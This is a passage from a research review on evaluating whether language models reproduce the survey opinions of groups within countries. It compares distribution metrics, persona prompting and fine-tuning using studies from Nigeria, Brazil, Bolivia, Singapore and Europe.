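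But averaging over subpopulations helps only if the subpopulations disagree with one another, and Jian and colleagues form theirs from gender, age, education and income. Suppose A and B are two religions whose members are alike in all four respects. Every subpopulation would then be half A and half B, its answers would look like the nation's, and Models Y and Z would both score a perfect 1 again.

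#### Answers that go together

The shares for each question also do not show how people's answers to different questions are related. Suppose a second question divides A and B exactly as the first does, and that people within each group answer the two questions independently. Across the whole country, the correlation between the answers would be 1.21 ÷ 1.65 = 0.73, because someone's first answer is a good clue to their group. Model Y draws each answer independently from the national shares, so its correlation would be zero. It would match the national distribution on both questions but would not reproduce the division between the two groups.

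Libovický therefore compares tables of correlations between answers to 143 questions from the World Values Survey. Among the set-ups he tested with English prompts, one using the model Mistral came closest to American answers on both his question-by-question measures. But its correlation table was 1.62 from the American one, while the tables of the six countries in the study were only 0.64 to 0.95 from each other. The model's answers were too rigidly tied to one another. This kind of measure can show that a model has missed a division even when the researcher doesn't know which group each respondent belongs to.

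### When the mean is enough

On a yes-or-no question, most of these measures give the same result. If 60% of people answer "yes" and a model does so 50% of the time, the difference in means, the total variation distance and the Wasserstein distance are all 0.10. These three measures can differ only when a question has three or more options.

Even then, the mean does less harm when opinion has a single peak. Suppose the invented nation had answered 10/40/40/10. Its mean would still be 2.5, but Model X's total variation distance would fall from 0.70 to 0.20. The model would still understate how many people hold strong views, but it would be right that most people hold moderate ones.

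A difference in means also has a direction, which a distance lacks. It can show whether a model is more or less religious than Brazilians, while a total variation distance of 0.2 shows only that the two differ. A difference in spread has a direction too. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, report Wasserstein distance, the size of the difference in means, and whether the model's answers are more or less spread out than people's. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions for 20 American groups. When the model answered repeatedly as an individual, its answers were far too alike, but the percentages it stated for a whole group were slightly too spread out. Wasserstein distance alone would have shown that the stated percentages were usually closer to people's answers, but not that the two methods erred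 in opposite directions on spread.

The strongest reason to use the mean is that small samples measure it well. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* points out that a distribution from 15 respondents is much less stable than one from 350. Suppose a group's answers to a ten-point question are spread evenly over 1 to 9, and a model's answers are spread evenly over 2 to 10. The model is one point too high, which is an error of 0.11 in both the difference in means (as a fraction of the scale) and total variation distance. If the survey reached only 32 members of the group, as the World Values Survey did with the Fulani, even a model that matched the whole group perfectly would differ from the sample by chance. With a simple random sample, that difference would be about 0.04 in the mean and 0.20 in total variation distance. The one-point error is therefore well above the noise in the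 mean but below it in total variation distance.

Wasserstein distance has most of the same advantage. In this example, a perfect model would be only about 0.05 away by chance, because random errors between neighbouring options, such as a few too many 4s and too few 5s, add little to the distance. For small groups and ordered options, it is probably a better choice than the mean, because it is nearly as stable and can still detect when a model's answers vary too little.

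Comparing whole distributions also requires more answers from the model. Libovický found that a mean-based score was stable with about 100 sampled answers, while KL divergence needed several hundred. Most of the earlier studies he lists had collected between one and ten.

### Rankings that change with the measure

Several recent studies apply more than one measure to the same answers. The clearest reversal in model rankings is in *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models with 52 young Koreans who had said in 2010 how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under 12 different promotions. Qwen3-VL-8B had the most accurate averages, with an error of 0.73 packs against 1.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini came first and Qwen fourth on Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions.

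Moon and colleagues also scored simple predictors made from the human data. One gave every shopper the true average for each promotion. Its average was therefore exactly right, but its Wasserstein distance was 2.67, worse than eight of the ten models (Gemini's was 1.47). Another ignored the promotions and always gave the overall human distribution, as Model Y does. Its distance was 0.64, lower than that of every model. For brand choice, a predictor that named the most common brand for every promotion had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.216, compared with 0.074 for one that gave the overall shares.

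Fifty-two noodle buyers are weak evidence about values, and the overall distribution did so well partly because the promotions changed people's purchases only modestly. But the groups within most countries also differ only modestly on most questions. A model that gives every group the national answers could therefore beat one that varies its answers by group, even when the researcher scores each group separately.

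The choice of measure can also change the ranking of countries. Libovický compared four small models with people in the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. When EuroLLM gave numerical answers in English, Germany was the worst match of the six by mean squared difference but the third best by KL divergence. China fell from second to fifth, and Iran was the best match on both. Across all his set-ups, the two measures correlated at only 0.47, ranging from 0.28 for LLaMA 3 to 0.83 for Mistral.

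Part of this disagreement comes from how he calculates the mean-based measure. He squares the difference between each sampled answer and the human average, which penalizes a model for varied answers as well as for a wrong average. On the invented question, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Model Y would score 0.18 and Model X 0.03. Model X would get the better (lower) score even though it never gives the country's two main answers and Model Y reproduces the country's distribution exactly.

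Results can also depend on whether a measure takes account of the order of the answer options. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested models on 59 questions about economic issues from an American survey. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, beat an equal split between the options in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, which takes account of order, but in only 11 by total variation distance, which doesn't. They often missed the exact shares while putting their answers near the right options. Among these models, Qwen3-14B was ahead of Olmo-3-32B by total variation distance (0.263 against 0.274) but behind it by Wasserstein distance (0.457 against 0.443), though gaps this small could easily be chance.

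*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports both Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein scores for World Values Survey answers, and the two scores rank the difficulty of the test sets differently. For the model Vicuna before any special training, the test set with the best Jensen-Shannon score had almost the worst Wasserstein distance. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which compares models with security experts, a score based on the chi-squared statistic produced a "markedly different ranking" from Jensen-Shannon divergence.

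The ranking of methods for making a model answer as a group can depend on whether researchers look at questions singly or together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a set of models trained further on Reddit posts from particular groups. The comparison used 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including Latin Americans as a whole. OpinionGPT came closer to people's answer distributions for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompts were better at reproducing which questions rise and fall together across groups, with a correlation of 0.16 with the human pattern, against 0.09 for OpinionGPT. Both correlations are very poor, since two random halves of the survey agreed at 0.999, and this failure by both methods matters more than the change in their ranking.

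Hu and colleagues found that total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence had a correlation of 0.92 on their benchmark. Switching between the two measures barely changed the ranking of eight leading models. GPT-4.1 fell from third to fifth, and the top two kept their places. This agreement is unsurprising because both measures compare whole distributions and ignore the order of the answer options. A researcher can probably replace one with the other without much effect on the results, but not replace either with the mean.

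## Whether models can answer as a named group

A model that answers with the national average for every group will be badly wrong on the questions that divide a country most. Telling the model which group to answer for might fix this. Subgroup steerability is how closely a model's answers match a group's real answers when the prompt tells it to answer as that group.

### What the test compares

Pew's question about whether the Quran should have a great deal of influence on Nigerian law can serve as an example. A steerability test would have four steps:

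1. Choose the groups and find their real answers. In Pew's survey, 59% of Muslims and 17% of Christians said yes.
2. Ask the model the question with a prompt that names the country and the group.
3. Measure the distance between the model's answers and the group's.
4. Ask again with a prompt that names only the country, and compare those answers with the same group's real ones.

The model's figures below are invented.

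| | Muslims | Christians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 59% | 17% | 42 points |
| Model told only the country | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Model told the country and religion | 75% | 10% | 65 points |

Naming the religion cuts the model's error about Christians from 23 points to 7. For Muslims, the fourth step shows a smaller drop, from 19 points to 16. The model also exaggerates the gap between the groups by about half, as the last column shows.

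The ratio of the model's gap to the real gap, *f*, is about 1.5 here. If the model's estimate for the whole country is right, its error about each group is |1 − *f*| times the error from giving everyone the national answer. The model's error is then smaller for any *f* between 0 and 2, so a model can exaggerate a difference considerably and still describe each group more accurately than the national average does.

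### How well models estimate a group's answers

SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, is probably the broadest test of this kind, though it uses a different comparison for the fourth step. Besides opinion surveys, it includes personality tests, ratings of jokes, choices between gambles, and dilemmas about self-driving cars. One part has 7,167 cases and covers broad populations. The other has 6,343 cases, each pairing a question with a named group. The cases in this second part come from five large surveys, with 1,531 from Afrobarometer and 1,245 from Latinobarómetro, so 44% come from Africa and Latin America.

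The prompt tells the model that it is a group of people with shared characteristics and asks what percentage of the group would choose each option. Post-trained models state the percentages, while for base models the researchers read the probabilities the model assigns to the options. All the questions are in English. For post-trained models, the test therefore measures how well a model can estimate a group's opinions. These estimates may differ from what the model says when a user asks it to speak as one member of the group.

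The score uses total variation distance, and compares the model with a guess that gives every option an equal share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people ÷ equal guess's distance from people)

If 17% of a group says yes, the equal guess of 50% is off by 33 percentage points. A model that estimates 27% is off by 10 points and scores 70. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that does no better than the equal guess scores 0. The score is calculated by dividing the model's error by the equal guess's error, which is close to zero when people divide almost evenly. This makes the score unstable, so Hu and colleagues divide by the equal guess's average error across the whole dataset instead.

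Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 at 34.52. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Even the best model's error was about 60% as large as that of someone who knew nothing about the people or the question.

On the cases that name a group, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's percentages were on average 0.183 from the real ones, compared with 0.362 for the equal guess. Sampling error explains only a small part of the model's error. Each group has at least 300 respondents, so in a simple random sample a perfect model would be off by about 0.02 on a yes-or-no question and about 0.05 on a question with five equally popular options.

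Larger models scored higher on SimBench. Llama 3.1's score rose from about 0 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion. Extra reasoning made little difference, lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 1.3 points and raising o4-mini's by 1.2. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. All 45 models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones. Today's best models would probably score higher, but it isn't clear by how much.

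#### Africa and Latin America

An earlier version of the study by Hu and colleagues gives scores by dataset for the broad populations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 47.8 on Afrobarometer and 19.6 on Latinobarómetro, and GPT-4.1 scored 48.7 and 2.2. A regression in the later version suggests that the models did not predict Africans' answers better than Latin Americans'. After allowing for how divided people were on each question, the models' average distance from the human answers was 0.037 smaller on Latinobarómetro. Latin Americans' answers were probably closer to an even split, which left the models less room to improve on a guess that gives every option equal probability.

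#### Which groups are hardest

Hu and colleagues compared models' scores for specific groups with their scores for the general population on the same questions. All five leading models in the comparison scored lower for groups, from 1.27 points lower for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.61 points lower for the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons at length. The gap varied more by type of group than by model.

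| Attribute in the prompt | Change in score | Approximate extra distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 | 0.036 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 | 0.018 |
| Religion | −4.83 | 0.017 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 | 0.016 |
| Urban or rural residence | −3.17 | 0.011 |
| Employment | −3.03 | 0.011 |
| Education | −2.55 | 0.009 |
| Marital status | −1.80 | 0.007 |
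| Age | −1.50 | 0.005 |
| Gender | −1.24 | 0.004 |

The last column converts the scores back into total variation distance, using the equal guess's average distance of 0.362. Even the largest loss is modest on this scale. When a model has to answer for people of a given level of religious practice, it misplaces about 3.6 percentage points more of the answers than in its estimate for the general population.

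Religion is the main division in Nigeria on questions about the state and the law, so the losses on religion matter there. In Brazil, how often people pray divides them in ways that religious affiliation doesn't, and models' losses are largest on religious practice. That result comes from Latin American, European and American respondents only, because Hu and colleagues didn't include religious practice among the attributes they took from Afrobarometer.

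Naming the group may still have helped in the cases SimBench records as losses. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 33% of Nigerians want the Quran to have a great deal of influence on the law, and estimates 50% for Nigerian Muslims when the true figure is 59%. SimBench would record a loss because the error is 0 for the country and 9 points for Muslims. Without the word "Muslim" in the prompt, however, the model would have answered 33% and been wrong by 26 points. SimBench shows that groups are harder to estimate than populations, but not whether a persona prompt helps.

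Hu and colleagues also chose the questions on which groups differed most, so they describe the losses as a probable upper bound. A test made up of such questions can detect when a model fails to predict real differences between groups, but will rarely detect when it predicts differences that do not exist. Urban and rural South Africans, for example, are almost equally likely to trust other ethnic groups, and if a model predicted a wide gap between them, SimBench would probably not detect the error.

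### Whether the groups lie within one country

The losses are averages over every country and survey. If the groups also combined people from different countries, such as all African Muslims, the results would not measure divisions inside Nigeria.

The groups seem to lie within countries. The description of the data that Hu and colleagues published gives people aged 30 to 49 in Kenya as its example of a group. An appendix to the paper counts the cases from each country, but its two column headings are probably swapped, because the African figures in the column labelled as broad populations add up to exactly 1,531, the number of Afrobarometer cases that name a group. If the headings are swapped, the cases that name a group include 19 from Nigeria, 54 from South Africa, 120 from Bolivia and 72 from Brazil.

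The paper gives no separate results for these countries, and 19 cases spread over several attributes would be too few to judge a model on Nigeria. The cases also name only one attribute besides the country, so they can't be used to compare Yoruba Muslims with Yoruba Christians, a comparison that could separate religion from ethnicity. Hu and colleagues left out such combinations because the groups would have been too small.

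Hu and colleagues report no result for ethnicity either, although ethnic group is on the list of Afrobarometer attributes. They don't explain why, but their minimum of 300 respondents per group is probably part of the reason. Afrobarometer interviews about 1,600 Nigerians, so a group needs nearly 19% of the sample to qualify. On the 2020 figures, the Hausa (28.0%) would qualify easily and the Yoruba (18.7%) would be borderline, while the Igbo (14.7%) and Fulani (5.6%) would not qualify. In South Africa, the Black majority would be the only racial group to qualify. The minimum is a sensible way to keep the human figures reliable, but it excludes the minorities that a national average can describe worst.

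The attributes taken from Latinobarómetro include religion, religiosity and city size but not ethnicity, so none of the 120 Bolivian cases can be used to test whether a model can answer as Aymara or Quechua people.

### Teaching a model how groups answer

A persona prompt can draw only on what a model has already learned about a group. Developers can also train the model on the group's survey answers, which is called fine-tuning. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tested both methods in Singapore, which has Chinese, Malay and Indian populations and several large religions. They used 2,012 people's answers to 214 World Values Survey questions and grouped these people by sex, age, ethnicity or religion, or by two of these at once, which produced 98 groups. The prompt described a typical Singaporean from a group, such as a Chinese Buddhist,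 and the model had to give that group's most common answer.

GPT-4.1 did so 57.4% of the time, the best result among the models without fine-tuning. The groups' most common answers differed most on religious values and least on trust and social ties, so a single national answer on religion is risky in Singapore, as it is in Nigeria.

Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned seven small open models and tested them on combinations left out of the training. For example, a model might train on Chinese people, Buddhists and Chinese women, and then answer as Chinese Buddhists. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. Sailor2, a model designed for South-East Asian languages, rose from 35.6% to 72.0% and overtook GPT-4.1 by a wide margin, while Phi-4-mini gained only 3 points.

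The test used new groups but repeated the questions from training. On 49 of the 214 questions, every group had the same most common answer. A model that learned one Singaporean answer to each question would have got all 49 right, along with many others. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning about Singapore as a whole rather than how its groups differ.

Fine-tuning also helped some groups more than others. Before it, the models were already better at answering as young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans. Afterwards, accuracy was 68% for Chinese people and 55% for Malays, 67% for the youngest adults and 58% for the oldest, and 64% for Christians and 59% for Muslims. On a measure that accounts for how far off each answer was, the relative gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew from 0.280 to 0.336. Fine-tuning on Nigerian survey data could also raise the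 average while leaving smaller groups further behind.

Little of the improvement carried over to ordinary conversation. When the models explained their views in free text, another model compared each reply with GPT-4.1's. The fine-tuned models won 24.7% of these comparisons, up from 23.6%.

Some of the "correct" answers in this test are doubtful because a group needed only 30 respondents to be included. Suppose 40% of a group would choose one option and 35% another. In a random sample of 30, the less popular option would come out ahead about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues found no relation between the size of a group and the lead of its most common answer, and concluded that small samples hadn't distorted their results. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same lead is much less reliable among 30 people than among 300.

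### Predicting individuals from a profile

Several studies give models the harder task of predicting each survey respondent's answers from a description of that person. Even perfect knowledge of how groups answer helps little with this. On the question about the Quran and Nigerian law, the most divisive in Pew's Nigerian results, guessing that every Nigerian would say no would be right 67% of the time, and guessing yes for Muslims and no for Christians would raise that to 74%. On whether the Bible should have a great deal of influence, knowing each person's religion wouldn't improve the guesses at all, because most Muslims and most Christians didn't choose that answer.

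In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) carried out the fourth step of the steerability test, asking the same questions with and without a persona. The personas described American respondents to the World Values Survey by gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Two small models answered 31 questions for each of more than 2,300 people.

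| | No persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Accuracy is the share of answers that matched the respondent's own, and random guessing would have matched 27.3%. Adding a persona of eight facts about the respondent made no significant difference to accuracy overall. It changed accuracy on a few questions, and the largest shifts tended to be in the smallest groups. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 37.1% for the 15 Orthodox Christians and fell from 40.9% to 38.3% for the 27 Buddhists. These changes could be due to chance because the groups are so small.

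The difference between larger groups was more stable. Without a persona, Qwen3 matched 40.3% of white respondents' answers and 35.2% of Black respondents'. With a persona that named the respondent's ethnicity and other attributes, it matched 40.7% and 36.8%, narrowing the gap from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

The study is good evidence that personas don't automatically make small models more accurate. Desmet and colleagues found that demographic facts explain little of what individuals think, so the study is much weaker evidence about whether a large model knows how groups differ.

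#### High scores without any variation

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) uses profiles of the 1,482 people in a 2024 national survey in Chile. Four models answered 16 questions for each profile under two types of prompt, producing 189,696 synthetic responses. One type gave the person's region, urban or rural residence, age, sex, education, social class and occupation, and the other added ideology and interest in politics.

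The models did best on trust. For trust in political parties, three of them reached an F1 score of 0.911. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of people who gave an answer that the model correctly identifies with the share of its predictions of that answer that are correct. The best scores were 0.842 for trust in Congress and 0.748 for trust in the courts. In a preliminary test of 13 models, the best score for rating the country's economic situation was 0.517. Questions about democracy and the economy's future were harder still.

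The study's highest scores are less impressive than they look, because they almost certainly come from cases in which the models gave the same answer for every profile. As the study coded the answers, 94% of Chileans gave the same response about political parties. A program that always gave this response would have an accuracy of 0.94, a precision of 0.94² = 0.883 and an F1 of 0.911, which are exactly the figures for all three models. The best scores on Congress fit the same pattern. Llama 4 Maverick did vary its answers about Congress, and it scored lower (0.807).

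González-Bustamante and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini's accuracy across groups. It was slightly more accurate for people aged 45 to 59 than for the youngest adults, but its accuracy didn't differ significantly between men and women or between urban and rural Chileans. Equal accuracy doesn't show that a model is steerable, because a model that gives everyone the same answer will be equally accurate for any two groups that hold the same views. The check didn't cover education or social class. Indigenous identity wasn't in the profiles, so the study can't show how well the models answer as Mapuche people, Chile's largest Indigenous group.

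More detail about a person didn't reliably help either. On the question about the country's economy, adding ideology and political interest raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 53.0% to 55.3% but lowered GPT-4o's from 49.2% to 43.9%.

A Brazilian study had more success, but it gave the models much more information. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, collected people's preferences among policies proposed by the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. They fine-tuned models on some of these choices and tested them on others. The models predicted individuals' choices better than assuming that people always prefer the policies of the candidate closest to their own political orientation. Adding the models' predictions to the choices of a small sample of people also gave a better estimate of all participants' preferences.

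The models did better than that rule, which shows that they had picked up something beyond left and right. But they were fine-tuned on real choices by Brazilians, which a persona prompt doesn't supply. The main results concern individuals and the participants as a whole, so they don't show whether a model could answer as a group such as evangelicals or people in the Northeast.

### The missing test in Africa and Bolivia

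No published study appears to report how well a model can answer as Indigenous Bolivians, or as an ethnic, religious or rural group within a single sub-Saharan African country. The closest studies, by AlKhamissi and colleagues and by Jian and colleagues, divide people in other ways, such as by education.

Most of the data for such a test exist. Afrobarometer's *South Africa R10 Codebook* (2026) describes a dataset with weights that correct for people's unequal chances of selection, including differences by region and between urban and rural areas. The World Bank's data catalogue page *urban or rural primary sampling unit (urbrur)* lists 24,772 urban and 27,984 rural respondents in the 39-country file from 2021 to 2023, an average of more than 600 urban and 700 rural people per country.

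Samples of this size are large enough to compare the main groups within a country. Afrobarometer's Nigerian sample contains roughly 800 Muslims and 800 Christians, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points on the gap between them, or 7 if clustering nearly doubles the variance. Several gaps in Pew's survey were far larger. South Africa's 1,600 interviews include about 110 Coloured respondents, and the margin on their gap with Black respondents is about 10 points before accounting for clustering. That is precise enough to study the 35-point gap on unfair treatment, but not most smaller gaps. Studying the Fulani would require pooling several survey rounds or oversampling them.

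Researchers should include questions on which groups agree as well as ones that divide them, so that the test can detect differences that appear only in a model's answers. They should also choose the questions using half of the respondents and score the models on the other half. If they used the same respondents for both, they would select some questions because of chance differences in the sample. The measured gaps between groups would then be wider than the real ones, and a model that estimated the real gaps correctly would seem to understate them.

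Each question would need at least three prompts: one that names only the country, one that adds the group, and one that adds two attributes, such as Yoruba and Muslim. Asking for the percentage of the group that would choose each answer would test the model's information about the group, and asking it many times to answer as a single member would test how it uses that information in the role. Repeating part of the test in Hausa or Zulu would show whether the results depend on prompting in English.

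For every group, the researchers would report the model's distance from the real answers with and without the group's name, beside the distance that a perfect model would show by chance. They would also report *f*, the share of the real gap that the model reproduces, for each question, because an average over all the questions could hide that a model exaggerates religious differences and misses regional ones. The model would need to beat a baseline that gives every group the country's true answers, since a persona prompt that does worse than that adds error.

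Bolivia's 2017 World Values Survey sample is large enough to compare highlanders with lowlanders, but who counts as Indigenous depends on how a survey asks. The prompt should therefore also use the survey's own wording. A model told to answer as "an Indigenous Bolivian" may answer for a narrower group than the respondents who chose Quechua or Aymara from a list, and would then lose points for describing different people.

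## Whose values appear when a model is told only the country

When a model is asked to answer as a Nigerian or a Brazilian and given no other details, its answers may be much closer to those of some Nigerians or Brazilians than to those of others.

To find out whose values a model's answers reflect, researchers have to compare them with each group's answers and account for how close the true national figure is to each group's. On Pew's question about the Quran and Nigerian law, the national figure of 33% is closer to the Christian figure than to the Muslim one, so a model that estimated 33% would be closer to Christians without being biased towards them. An estimate of 22% would be biased towards Christians, because it is 11 points below the national figure, in the direction of the Christian one.

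Nobody appears to have published this comparison for ethnic or religious groups in Nigeria or Brazil. The closest evidence comes from Asia and Europe.

### Country personas in four Asian communities

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports the values of 924 people: 342 in Singapore, 210 in China, and 186 each in Japan and South Korea. Its dataset, Re3Culture, includes nobody from Africa or Latin America. Participants filled in two standard values questionnaires and wrote answers to everyday dilemmas. The researchers then had language models answer as members of each group and measured how far the results were from that group's values.

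The models' values tended to be closer to those of adults aged 18 to 44 than to those of older people. In Singapore, they were also closer to those of Chinese, Indian and Malay participants than to those of smaller groups such as Eurasians. Which groups the models favour depends on how a community is divided, and in China the researchers sampled people by region rather than ethnicity. Adding demographic details to the prompt didn't remove these differences between groups.

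A perfect model would show some of the same pattern, because about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese and chance makes every model look worse for a group with few participants, such as the Eurasians. But group size can't explain why the models did well for Indians, who make up less than a tenth of residents.

Another result suggests a reason. Participants answered the dilemmas twice, once for themselves and once as they thought their community expected. In nearly all the communities, the models' answers were closer to the second set. A model told only "Singaporean" may therefore answer according to the country's public image, in which Chinese, Malays and Indians all feature prominently. If the same happens with "Nigerian", the answers will reflect what people believe Nigerians think, which may differ from what most Nigerians think.

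Yao and colleagues also found that demographic groups within a community differed from each other almost as much as the communities did. On one of the questionnaires, the average difference was 0.306 between groups and 0.354 between communities. The figure for groups is probably too high, because the study's groups are necessarily smaller than its communities and smaller samples differ more by chance. Chance differences between two groups of 40 people are more than twice as large as those between two communities of 200.

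### Which Europeans the models resemble

If a prompt doesn't even name a country, a model's answers show whose values it gives by default. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 people from the 2023–2024 European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. The team, at Ghent University, used commercial models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They put each question to each model 20 times in English and kept its commonest answer. They then scored every respondent on every question:

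score = 1 − (distance between the person's answer and the model's ÷ number of options)

If a person chose 2 on a five-point scale and the model chose 5, the person would score 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Each person's overall score is an average over the 45 items that every model answered, some of which are alternative wordings of the same question.

Scores rose with education, income and interest in politics. They were lower for religious people than for non-religious people, and lowest of all for Muslims, at 0.035 below the average. The table shows some of the gaps, averaged over the ten models.

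| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People finding it hardest to manage | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |
| People of Western immigrant background | People of non-Western immigrant background | 0.007 |

Urban and rural residence showed no clear trend, though people on farms or in the countryside scored highest, at 0.0145 above the average.

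These gaps are averages over many questions, so a small gap can hide large differences on a few of them. If the Muslim shortfall of 0.035 were the same on every question, Muslims' answers would be about a sixth of a step further from the models' on a five-point scale. If it came entirely from five of 40 questions, their answers to those five would be 1.4 steps further away. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions on gender equality and homosexuality explain much of the religious pattern, because most models refuse to answer them or favour equal rights.

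The gaps between religious groups, including the 0.051 gap between Protestants and Muslims, partly reflect where people live. Many of Europe's Protestants are in the Nordic countries, where scores were high, and many Orthodox Christians are in the Balkans, where scores were low.

A model's overall score is less informative than these comparisons. Average scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 often chose the middle of the scale. A model that always chose 3 on a five-point scale would score at least 0.6 with every respondent, because no answer is more than two points from 3.

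#### Country or social group

Wightman and colleagues then asked how well they could predict a person's score from their country, and how well from 15 social attributes, such as education, income, religion and age. Country alone explained between 7.3% of the variation in scores (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6). For every model, country explained about as much as the 15 attributes together, or more. Combining country and the attributes explained the most, from 27.8% for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, but still left more than half of the variation between people unexplained.

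Each model gave one fixed answer to each question, so all of this variation comes from the people. The percentages are much higher than the 7.4% of value variation that Desmet and colleagues found between countries, probably in large part because each score averages many questions. For example, if only 2% of the variation on each question were between countries, always in the same direction, and each person's answers were otherwise unrelated, the country share for a 40-question average would be 45%, because averaging cancels most of the individual variation but none of the country difference.

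Countries' average scores might differ only because some countries have more graduates or more religious people. But when the researchers reweighted each country's sample to have roughly the same social mix as the whole survey, the spread of the averages hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, it fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. A Swede and a Bulgarian with similar schooling, income and religion would still tend to get different scores.

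How much country explained relative to social group depended on the questions. The full set covers subjects such as climate change, trust and European unification. Twenty-one of the questions describe a person, such as someone who thinks people should always follow rules, and ask respondents how much they resemble that person. On these, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models than it did on the full set, and less than the social attributes did. For Claude Opus 4.6, country still explained far more than the social attributes. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to questions on public issues reflect a country's political climate and media, while the descriptions measure more abstract values.

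People's abstract values are also a weak guide to what they want in a particular case. In the Re3Culture data, participants' answers to the same kind of questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that answers a values questionnaire as Nigerian Christians do might therefore still give different advice about a family dispute than they would.

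### Repeating the study in Africa and Latin America

Wightman and colleagues call for the same analysis with Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro. Afrobarometer's last completed round is about the same size as their European sample, and Latinobarómetro's is a little over a third as large, so the main difficulties are in the design.

The European study recorded ethnicity mainly by asking whether people felt part of their country's ethnic majority. That question makes little sense in Nigeria, which has no ethnic majority. An African version would need to record each person's specific ethnic group, home language, religion and region, and a Bolivian one would need a stated criterion for who counts as Indigenous.

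Ethnic group would predict scores partly because it identifies the country. Sweden and Bulgaria both have graduates, but nearly every Igbo in an African survey will be Nigerian. A comparison of "country alone" with "social attributes alone" would therefore be biased against country. The simplest solution is to subtract each country's average from its people's scores and measure how much of the remaining variation ethnicity, religion and region explain.

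In Europe, letting the effect of each attribute vary with country and with the other attributes barely improved the predictions, so the social pattern seems to be similar across the continent. Researchers couldn't assume the same of Africa, because Muslims are a large minority or a majority in some countries and a tiny minority in others, and the distance between their answers and a model's may vary with their share of the population.

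Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions that at least one model always refused, mostly about controversial topics or particular institutions. In Nigeria, dropping such questions could remove those on which Muslims and Christians differ most. Reporting each model's refusals by subject and scoring it on everything it answers would be better. Each prompt should also be tested with and without the country's name, to show whether naming Nigeria brings a model's answers closer to those of all Nigerians or only some.

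### What a local language signals

In a multilingual country, the language of a prompt is a clue to the user's background within the country, although it is often treated as just another way of specifying the country. Someone who writes in Hausa is probably from northern Nigeria and probably Muslim, or may come from Niger, where Hausa is also widely spoken. Someone who writes in Yoruba is probably from south-western Nigeria, but the language is little help in guessing their religion. Swahili is a common second language for many ethnic groups in Kenya, so it is a weaker clue to ethnicity than Hausa is. In Bolivia, Aymara or Quechua suggests an Indigenous speaker, probably with roots in the highlands, while almost anyone might write in Spanish. Portuguese is a fairly good sign that a user is Brazilian, but it doesn't indicate which group of Brazilians they belong to.

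This can make a good answer look bad. Suppose 95% of Hausa speakers and half of Yoruba speakers are Muslim, and people of the same religion answer Pew's question about the Quran the same way, whatever their language.

| Language of the question | Accurate share for its speakers | Distance from the national figure (33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 57% | 24 points |
| Yoruba | 38% | 5 points |

If answers are scored against the national figure, a model that correctly estimated Hausa speakers' views would be 24 points off, while one that ignored the prompt's language and gave the national figure would score perfectly. The second model would be wrong about the people most likely to write the prompt. Tests of local-language prompts therefore need to compare the model's answers with those of people who speak the language.

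When almost everyone in a country speaks one language, prompting a model in that language can make its answers much more accurate. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to answer as Jordanians on whether freedom or security matters more. In English, the model gave freedom a 100% probability, although 90% of Jordanians choose security. In Arabic, it gave security a 79% probability. Across 27 countries, asking in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish usually improved accuracy, but it made the Llama 3 models less accurate for some Arabic-speaking countries and Qwen2.5-3B less accurate for some Spanish-speaking ones. The test included no language from sub-Saharan Africa and no Indigenous language from Latin America.

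#### Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili

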